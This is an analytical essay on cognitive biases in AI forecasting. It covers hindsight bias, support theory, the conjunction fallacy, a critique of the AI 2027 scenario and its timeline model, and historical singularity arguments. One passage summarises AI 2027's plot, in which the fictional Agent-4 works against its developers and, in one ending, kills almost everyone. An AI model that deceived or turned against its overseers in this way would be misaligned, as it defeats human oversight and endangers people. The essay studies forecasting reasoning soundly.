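Fischhoff's students knew almost nothing about the events they judged, whereas Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. They found that experts were especially likely to reject the idea that history had nearly taken another course if they had a high need for closure (a preference for definite explanations and a dislike of open questions) or were strongly committed to a general law of politics. For example, an expert who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably prevents war has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in war.

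Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to draw two kinds of curve. An inevitability curve for the missile crisis showed how likely a peaceful ending was at each point until it became certain. An impossibility curve showed how likely any more violent ending was at each point until it became impossible. The crisis could end only peacefully or violently, so the two probabilities should add up to 100% at every point. If one group of experts put peace at 70% and a separate group put violence at 45%, the total would be 115%, so at least one group would have to be wrong.

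An excess like this would suggest that peace looks more certain to people who think about why it came than to people who think about how violence might have broken out, but it would not show which group was closer to the truth. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy said that the odds of the Soviets going to war had seemed to him between one in three and even.

Tetlock and Lebow then asked some of the experts to split the violent endings into narrower cases. An expert might judge fighting that stayed in the Caribbean separately from fighting that spread to Europe. Support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities, predicts that splitting an outcome this way will raise the total probability people assign to it. Many of the experts surprised themselves when they thought through particular what-if scenarios. Tetlock and Lebow also ran a similar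 experiment on the West's rise to world dominance.

The two kinds of curve should also agree about dates. The year in which Western dominance became inevitable must also be the year in which every alternative became impossible. An expert who gave an earlier year for inevitability would be implying that, for a time, the West was bound to become dominant and yet might not have done so.

Amodei's statement that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor is the kind of judgement that an inevitability curve records. The same judgement can be framed in reverse by asking when every future without powerful AI became impossible. "1947", the year of the first transistor, would be an odd answer, because a nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 could have halted computer research for generations.

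Unpacking can make experts take other histories more seriously without making their probabilities more accurate. If they raise the chances of the alternatives, they also have to lower the chance of the real outcome to match. Tetlock and Lebow warned that the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the more likely they are to give too much probability to too many of them. Unpacking can therefore replace false certainty with probabilities that add up to more than 100%. They advise considering both why the real outcome happened and how others might have happened, then adjusting the two sets of judgements until they are consistent.

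The link between need for closure and rejecting alternatives is a correlation, so it does not show that one causes the other. Both experiments were about political history, and experts may judge the history of technology differently.

### From remembered inventions to forecasts

Hindsight bias concerns the past, so it affects forecasts only if people's view of the past shapes what they expect next, which is plausible. Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* lists among the errors of historical judgement a tendency to exaggerate how predictable a future event is when it resembles something in the past. Someone who thinks the internet was bound to transform society, and that AI resembles the internet, may conclude that AI is bound to do the same.

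People mostly remember the inventions that succeeded, since those that nobody built leave little trace. Fischhoff quotes the historian E. H. Carr's remark that history is mainly a record of what people did, "not of what they failed to do". This selective memory affects how people treat expert doubt. Suppose experts dismissed 40 proposed technologies, of which 10 succeeded, and endorsed 20, of which 15 succeeded. Their opinions were useful, because the technologies they endorsed succeeded three times as often as those they dismissed. But someone who remembers only the 10 successes that experts had dismissed will think expert doubt means nothing, or is even a good sign.

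Writers also tend to tell the history of a successful invention as a straight line. Fischhoff notes that historians are expected to tell a good story, in which every relevant detail fits and the uncertainty of the time disappears. The economic historian R. H. Tawney had complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". In 1900, American factories made more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol cars. A history that runs directly from Karl Benz's petrol car of 1886 to Henry Ford's Model T leaves out the years when buyers could not have known which type would win. Similarly, a history of AI that runs from the first neural networks of the 1950s to the chatbots of the 2020s leaves out the 1980s, when companies invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules.

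People also compress time when they look back. Fischhoff gives the example of ancient Rome's great slave-worked estates. Historians may identify the moment when these estates were doomed without noticing that the estates took another two and a half centuries to disappear. A forecaster who made the same mistake about technology would expect a change that seems inevitable to come too soon.

A neat explanation of the past may also be a poor guide to the future, because a historian with enough possible causes to choose from can explain any sequence of events perfectly. Fischhoff compares such an explanation to a suit cut so closely to one man in one pose that it will not fit anyone else, or even the same man once he breathes out. Statisticians call this overfitting and check for it by testing a rule on new cases, which people who draw lessons from the history of inventions rarely do.

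Experiments on patent decisions provide evidence that hindsight affects judgements about past technology. Patent law requires an invention to be non-obvious, and courts have to decide this after they have seen the invention. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) found that hindsight distorted these decisions more than it distorted other legal judgements, and that instructions warning jurors about the bias did not solve the problem. The study did not measure what people expected from the next invention.

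Other experiments have examined predictions, but not about technology. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, with 608 participants. People read about a scientific study and estimated how likely it was that repeating it would give the same result. Those who had learned the first result as fact were more confident than those who had only imagined getting it, by 0.40 standard deviations. Both groups were reasoning from the same first result, so the extra confidence did not come from extra evidence. Roese and Vohs also describe a horse-racing experiment in which people became more confident about similar future bets after the researchers encouraged them to show hindsight bias.

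No known experiment has tested whether hindsight about past inventions makes people more certain about future ones, so this step is an inference. Researchers could test it by giving some people a history of an invention that leaves out its rivals and failures, giving others a history that includes them, and then asking both groups for forecasts about an unrelated technology.

Even if the inference is correct, forecasters can still learn from what has happened. Roese and Vohs point out that knowing outcomes helps people make present and future decisions, but leads to errors when they judge what others could have known earlier. The success of large neural networks is evidence about what such networks can do. Forecasters go wrong if they also conclude that this success was obvious in advance, and therefore that they can see the next decade just as clearly. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*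 (2025), Fischhoff warns that people who see no surprises in the past can end up facing many in the future.

Those surprises could make forecasts either too high or too low. Funding for AI research fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and these "AI winters" can look just as inevitable in retrospect as the later successes. A forecaster who believes the winters had to happen may be too sure that the current boom will end the same way, and so expect too little of AI.

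## Why does a detailed story of the future seem more likely?

People judge a future event more probable after they explain or imagine it. This is called the explanation effect, and it resembles the way a good explanation can make a past event look inevitable. Anyone who reads a month-by-month account of AI overtaking humanity has to imagine that outcome at length, which is a reason to be wary of how convincing the account feels. Critics of detailed forecasts can also err by attacking one route to an outcome and forgetting the others.

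### The explanation effect

Before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Ford winning thought his victory more likely than the other group did. Neither group had learned anything new about the candidates, so the difference was not a response to evidence.

Earlier researchers had found that explaining an event makes it seem more likely, and attributed this to people building causal connections. In *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event*, Carroll (1978) proposed the simpler explanation that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it (the availability heuristic).

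Other psychologists found the same pattern in sport. *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, 2006) describes a 1983 experiment in which people who explained a hypothetical result of a football game gave that result a higher probability than people who explained the opposite result. In a 1984 study, people gave reasons why an event might and might not happen, and the side they considered first influenced their judgement more.

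The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). On his account, people who have to explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. The assumption changes how they frame the problem, how they weigh each fact and what they look for next. They become more confident in that possibility and less confident in the others, which they have not examined in the same way.

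Suppose somebody has to explain how AI could automate all AI research by 2030. Rapid progress in coding seems important to them because it fits the story, and they start looking for ways that companies could get around a shortage of chips. Somebody who has to explain why automation failed to arrive would start with the shortage and might treat the progress in coding as a detail. Both could become more confident in the outcome they explained, so the effect can inflate confidence in sceptical forecasts as easily as in bold ones.

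Koriat and colleagues found that people overestimate an outcome even when nobody asks them to explain or imagine it. They showed 30 students 45 pairs of Hebrew words, each made up of a cue and an answer. For each pair, the students estimated what percentage of people would give the answer as the first word that came to mind when they heard the cue. The average estimate was 49.6%, and the true average was 9.4%. Every student guessed too high. Koriat and colleagues think that seeing the answer draws attention to whatever in the cue fits it, so the link looks obvious.

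An error this large probably does not carry over to AI forecasts, because a cue word has dozens of possible answers, whereas AGI either arrives by a given date or does not. But the experiment is still a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts. If a forecaster asks "How likely is superintelligence if the current trend continues?", mentioning superintelligence may make the trend seem more likely to lead to it.

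### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed event more probable than a broader event that includes it. For example, every flood caused by an earthquake is a flood, so a flood must be at least as probable as a flood caused by an earthquake.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1983 by asking two groups of students to estimate the probability of a disaster. One group judged a flood somewhere in North America in which more than 1,000 people drown. The other judged an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood alone and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. The earthquake gave the flood a cause, which made the disaster easier to believe.

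Professional forecasters made a similar error. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about the coming year. Some judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

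Either group could have been further from the truth. The detailed version may have led people to guess too high, or the people who read only "a flood" may have forgotten about Californian earthquakes and guessed too low. In the second case, the story reminded readers of a real danger. A detailed AI scenario could likewise mislead its readers or remind them of a risk they had overlooked.

The best-known example of the fallacy is the "Linda problem". Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. About 85% of students judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

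Later researchers have found the fallacy many times, but its size depends on how they test it. When Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin repeated the Linda problem in 2010, 58% of people working alone made the error, but only 33% did when they could earn money for a correct answer. Some critics, such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argue that many people interpret "probable" as "plausible", or take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. These misreadings probably explain part of the result, but they are less likely to explain the flood experiment, in which nobody saw the two descriptions side by side.

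### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler offered a general explanation in 1994. Support theory holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. When someone compares a hypothesis A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is:

P(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

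The theory makes two main predictions:

- If B is simply "not A", the judged probabilities of A and B add up to 100%.
- Unpacking a description raises its support or leaves it unchanged, because the specific cases remind people of possibilities they had overlooked.

An invented example shows how much the wording could change a forecast even when the evidence stays the same. A forecaster gives "AGI by 2040" a support of 6 and "no AGI by 2040" a support of 4, so the chance of AGI is 6/10, or 60%. If someone splits "no AGI" into a technical plateau (3), a shortage of chips or money (2) and a war or treaty (2), its support rises to 7 and the chance of AGI falls to 6/13, or 46%. If someone instead splits "AGI" into three routes with a total support of 10 and leaves "no AGI" whole, the chance of AGI rises to 10/14, or 71%.

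Tversky and Koehler found effects of this kind when they asked students about causes of death in the United States. One group estimated that 58% of deaths had natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their estimates added up to 73%. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found the same effect among doctors in a 1995 study. Each doctor read about a heart attack patient and judged the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one outcome had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. Tetlock and Lebow's work on the missile crisis, described in the previous section, relies on the same prediction.

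Support theory describes a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking a category into unusual examples can lower its judged probability. People who read "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" seem to think about those diseases and neglect the common ones. Someone who lists only far-fetched routes to AGI might therefore make AGI seem less likely. Other researchers have found cases where the judged probabilities of A and "not A" do not add up to 100%.

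### Steps and routes

Suppose a forecast depends on eight steps, and each has a 90% chance of succeeding if the earlier steps have succeeded. Each step looks likely, but the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. A reader who finds each step of the story convincing may think the whole story is probable, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right.

Suppose that a second, independent route with eight steps of its own leads to the same result. Each route fails 57% of the time, so both fail 32% of the time (0.57 × 0.57), and at least one succeeds 68% of the time. The result can therefore be likely even if the first route will probably fail.

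The essayist Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, accuses sceptics of this mistake. They focus on one way a technology might work, find a step that looks difficult, and conclude that the technology will not arrive. But a technology fails only if every approach to it fails. Critics of the Wright brothers would have been right that their methods could never reproduce the flight of a bird, but this did not mean that people could not fly. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several methods at once because they expected at least one to work.

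Gwern accepts that a chain of steps is sometimes the right model. A law of physics can rule out every route at once, or every route can depend on one difficult step. Independence matters a great deal here, as the figures for steps with a 90% chance show:

| Ways to reach the result | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One route with eight steps | 43% |
| Two routes that share their first four steps | 58% |
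| Two routes with no steps in common | 68% |

Routes to advanced AI probably share some steps. For example, most need many advanced chips, so a long supply interruption could block several routes at once. Gwern's historical examples are also mostly technologies that succeeded. His argument is a good reason to expect people to eventually find a route that works, but it is weaker support for any particular date, since trying other routes takes time.

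The warning about steps and Gwern's reply are compatible because they apply to different claims. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one story. To find the probability of the outcome, a forecaster has to add up the probabilities of all the stories that lead to it, counting each story once.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known recent story of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, published on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group. He had some credibility as a forecaster because he had written an essay in 2021 about the coming years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who did not check the essay's date could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history of those years.

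In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems that speed up its own research. In late 2025 it has Agent-1, which is very good at helping with AI research. By early 2027 the company has automated coding. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Superintelligence follows within months. OpenBrain is also competing with a Chinese rival that has stolen one of its models.

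The story splits when researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going because it fears losing its lead, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts Agent-4 and builds systems that people can understand better. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

*AI 2027* has two endings. The race ending was written first, and the more hopeful one starts from roughly the same premises. *AI 2027* also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The fate of humanity is not inevitable in the scenario, because it depends on a decision that people make in the autumn of 2027, but superintelligence arrives soon in both endings. In the terms of support theory, *AI 2027* unpacks what might happen after AI becomes superhuman, but leaves the possibility that AI does not become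 superhuman in the 2020s as a single, unexplored case.

### Is *AI 2027* a Linda problem?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, compared the AI 2027 scenario to the Linda problem. He argued that people love vivid, concrete scenarios but are bad at estimating their probability. He said the scenario depended on a series of unlikely events, all of which had to happen. As an illustration, he supposed that it required eight independent conditions and gave each a 5% chance, which he called generous. The chance of all eight is then about 1 in 26 billion.

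Marcus is right that the exact sequence of events was always very unlikely, but his calculation depends almost entirely on the 5% he assigns to each step, for which he gives no detailed evidence. With eight steps at 50% each, the chance of the full sequence is 1 in 256, and at 90% it is 43%. The steps are also not independent. If a company builds an AI that codes better than any human, an AI that does research better than any human becomes much more likely. Marcus also says in some places that a failed step would delay the timeline, and in others that it would destroy the whole scenario. A late Agent-2 would make the dates wrong without making the race ending impossible.

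The authors described their story as "one of many possible futures" and did not claim that this exact version was probable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true. The authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and he thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when any one of them is unlikely. One advantage is that other people can check them against events.

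This answers the charge that the authors committed the conjunction fallacy, but their readers might still commit it. Some readers seem to have taken the date too literally. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's reminder that 2027 had never been the certainty many people assumed.

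Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. These facts don't show how much the scenario changed readers' beliefs. Marcus's comparison with Linda is an analogy with older experiments, so it doesn't measure the effect on readers either.

An experiment could measure the effect by randomly assigning people to read *AI 2027*, or an equally detailed scenario in which progress stalls, or a plain list of the evidence behind both, and then asking them how likely superhuman AI is by 2030. If readers of *AI 2027* gave much higher estimates than readers of the list, and readers of the other scenario gave much lower ones, the storytelling would be responsible. If readers of *AI 2027* gave estimates no higher than readers of the list, they would be responding to the evidence.

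### Why 2027?

Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 when the authors began writing. By publication, his had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. According to Astral Codex Ten, they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year and because changing the story would have been a nuisance. The same post suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

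The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, as the invented forecast in the first section did. The August 2026 forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) have this shape. They estimate the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

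| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland gave a 40% chance to the two and a half years before his median and another 40% to the four decades after it. His most likely year was therefore probably before 2030, even though he gave 2030 or later a 50% chance.

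Choosing the most likely year was defensible, since a scenario could hardly cover a whole probability distribution. But a date in a title is easier to remember than the distribution behind it, and the authors' explanation didn't reach the front page of the website until more than seven months after publication.

### The timeline model

The authors supported the scenario with a mathematical model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that does the work of an AI company's best programmers far faster and more cheaply. The model used two methods. One estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. The other extended a trend in AI's "time horizon", as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon of one hour at 80% reliability means an AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person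 an hour.

The time-horizon method started at 15 minutes in 2025, with a first doubling after 4.5 months. It gave roughly 40% of its weight to steady exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. Another 40% or so went to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

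As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. On this curve, AI can complete tasks of unlimited length within four years. The table compares the curves for the targets that two of the forecasters chose, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. It leaves out a further adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| Target time horizon | Steady growth | Superexponential growth |
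|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| Unlimited | Never | 45 months |

A computational physicist who went through the model's code in 2025 objected that this curve largely determines the result in advance. Raising the target from 1.5 months to 10 years makes the task about 80 times as long, but delays the superhuman coder by less than eight months. The starting point also matters surprisingly little. Even if AI could manage only 15-*nanosecond* tasks in 2025, the model would still predict that it reaches the lower target in under four years. The 10% figure strongly affects the result, but the original model included no uncertainty about it, and there was little evidence for it.

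One reason to expect some acceleration is that an AI that can do everything people can do should succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon has to become unlimited eventually. A formula can also be a reasonable approximation for a few years even if it later produces absurd results. But neither argument supports choosing 10% over, say, 3%, and using 3% would move the point at which the time horizon becomes unlimited from 45 months to 150.

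Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because forecasters disagree strongly about how fast the trend will accelerate. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges a separate error in the curve on the published graph. By early 2026, time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Anyone who relied on the graph would have expected faster progress than the model implied.

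These flaws weaken the model as evidence for 2027, but they do not show that 2027 was too early. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes he could not identify.

### The scenario's record

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that measurable quantities had progressed about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The August update, which used more data and a revised set of measures, put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. The predictions below come from the two reviews. SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix real software bugs.

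| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Hit |
| AI agents appear in mid-2025 but struggle to gain widespread use | Broadly as predicted | Hit |
| Coding automation is the main development of early 2026 | Broadly as predicted | Hit |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months behind on one index, which may understate the gap | Close |
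| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Miss |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 | Late |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months | Miss |
| China merges its main AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it | Miss |

The largest error concerned public opinion. The survey the authors had chosen to measure how much people care about AI showed no increase, though they suspect it was a poor measure. They also overestimated how secure the leading companies would be against hackers and insiders.

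The group grades its own forecast, so it has some freedom in how to count. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the pace from about 65% to 75%. In an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a member of the group explained that AI's effect on research speed scored very low mostly because the group had changed its estimate of the starting point. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* publishes evidence for and against each prediction, but it uses the group's grades as one of its reference points.

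Marcus's predictions also had mixed results. In 2025 he doubted that AI would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of the year. He was largely right, since the AI Futures Project found that AI helped a lot with coding but less with other parts of research. But he expected agents like Agent-1 to remain at the demonstration stage for years, and by September 2025 Anthropic was already earning more than $500 million a year from its coding agent.

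So far the record covers only the early part of the story. Correct predictions about revenue and coding are evidence that the authors understand the industry, but little evidence about whether an AI that automates research will become superintelligent within months or turn against people.

### The latest timelines

The authors have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. By late 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and newspapers reported that he was backing away from his prediction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, brought it back to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

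In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to the pace of research five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by then. They all now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

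The full title of their post sounds more certain than these numbers. It says that the intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress by AI that improves itself, looks set to "happen in 2027 after all". The forecasts in the post are probabilities, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The authors want companies to pause, so they clearly do not believe that the outcome is inevitable, but someone who reads only the title could easily think that they do.

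Several forecasting methods gave similar dates, but such agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share inputs. In August, Kokotajlo argued that agreement among three ways of predicting the Automated Coder justified more confidence. However, he had chosen the main inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Several of the November methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in those sources would affect them together.

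The METR estimate is difficult to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then removed the most important evidence from the published report to protect commercial secrets. The estimate also measures progress on well-specified tests, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier. Using OpenAI's internal data, he finds that the length of real research tasks its AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied. METR's estimate and Naam's finding could both be correct, because AI might be improving quickly on tests and more slowly at the work that the *AI 2027* scenario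 depends on.

Other forecasters accept that AI is accelerating but dispute how far it will go. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thinks some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected when it is only possible. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report, which concerns the automation of AI research, contains no evidence that automated researchers could quickly build AI that beats experts in every other field, where useful data may be harder to collect. People who already doubted this have no new reason to believe it.

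Tadepalli asks what evidence supports a step that many routes to superintelligence share, which is more useful than multiplying eight invented probabilities. If automated AI research leads quickly to expert-level ability in other fields, the forecast dates are reasonable. Otherwise, AI could transform AI research in 2027 but take many more years to transform everything else.

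## How do arguments for a singularity arrive at certainty?

Since the early 20th century, long before *AI 2027*, writers have argued for versions of the idea that one breakthrough will quickly bring all the others. They usually started from evidence that could support only a probability, then became certain at a later step, when they treated a trend as a law of nature or dropped a condition they had stated earlier. Such a forecast may still be right, but its evidence justifies less confidence than its author expresses.

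### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams measured progress by the world's coal output, which he noted had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Steamships seemed to fit the same rate. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for each decade back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which Adams thought accurate enough.

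Adams then extended the acceleration back to 1400 and beyond, with almost no data. He wrote that one could assume any doubling period for the 18th century. By the end of the chapter he was calling the acceleration a law, "definite and constant as any law of mechanics", that would not slow down to suit people, though he had added no evidence that 60 years of coal figures reflected a law.

In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams calculated a date. He divided history into phases and assumed that each lasted the square root of the one before, measured in years:

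| Phase | Length | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 300 years | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, or about 17.5 years | 1917 |
| Ethereal | √17.5, or about 4 years | 1921 |

Human thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities. Fisher and Severini report that Adams expected this by 2025, but that was his alternative date, which assumed the mechanical phase lasted 100 years longer.

The method cannot give a meaningful date, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. If Adams had worked in months, the limit would have come in 1905, before he wrote the essay.

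Adams was less certain than his law implied. He allowed that an "indefinitely long stationary period" might follow the last phase, and that the mind would reach its limits if it grew like a plant. Growth in coal output did slow. World coal output has grown roughly tenfold since 1900, while doubling every decade would have multiplied it about 4,000 times by 2020.

### Good's intelligence explosion

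The British statistician I. J. Good argued from what a machine could do, not from a historical trend. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

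Good was much less sure that anybody would build the first machine, which he thought "more probable than not" within the 20th century. A book chapter critical of singularity forecasts, *Machines of Loving Grace*, notes that in 1962 he had thought a similar breakthrough likely by 1978. Both dates passed without a breakthrough, but that isn't evidence about what such a machine would do.

The weak step is the one Good called unquestionable. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take a long time to do it. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor gains 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. Now suppose instead that each successor gains 10 points over its designer, and that the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes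 half as long as the one before. Ability then grows without limit within 24 months.

Both series fit Good's premises, so the premises cannot establish that an explosion would happen. Fisher and Severini describe the choice as a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that new innovations have to overcome. Progress accelerates only if the innovations outpace the bottlenecks. Good's argument gives a reason to think they might, since the machines would add to the research effort, but settling the question requires evidence about how much harder each improvement is than the last.

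Treating an explosion as certain rather than likely can change the overall forecast. If the first machine has a 60% chance of existing and an explosion is certain to follow, the chance of an explosion is 60%. If an explosion has only a 70% chance of following, the overall chance falls to 42%, and the forecast changes from "probably" to "probably not".

### Vinge's missing "if"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, stated flatly in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own." In the same passage, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge writes that an author who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to prevent this.

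According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge was more certain that the singularity would happen than how, and considered the technical process behind it unimportant and not yet possible to predict. Such confidence can be reasonable when there are records of similar events. An actuary can be almost sure that a man of 90 will die within 30 years without knowing what will kill him, because the actuary has records of millions of deaths. A forecast of a singularity can't be based on such records, because there are none.

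*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: individual computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge counted this variety as a reason for confidence. He also wrote that the first three routes depended largely on better computer hardware, so all three would have been blocked if hardware had stopped improving.

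In a few paragraphs of the same essay, Vinge considers the possibility that the Singularity won't happen. He describes a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people had assumed, in which case computers at the time might be ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity".

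He continued, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He reasoned that competition would drive it, because any country that banned the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. A few paragraphs later, he called the singularity an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology. He had dropped the "if" without settling the dispute about the brain. The competition argument, even if sound, shows only that people will build what they can build.

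Vinge was more careful with his dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that allows for error and lets people check him. That period has four years left. His later work also gave more room to failure. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) offered four scenarios, three of them based on different futures for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

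In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody learns to write software that can exploit better hardware. Demand for new chips falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails before chips reach any physical limit. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, which is a claim about probability and more defensible than his claim in 1983.

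### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil revived Adams's idea with much better data. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. Kurzweil accepts that a single technology usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argues that when one technology levels off, another replaces it and grows faster, so progress as a whole remains exponential. In computing, for example, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and chips holding many transistors replaced single ones.

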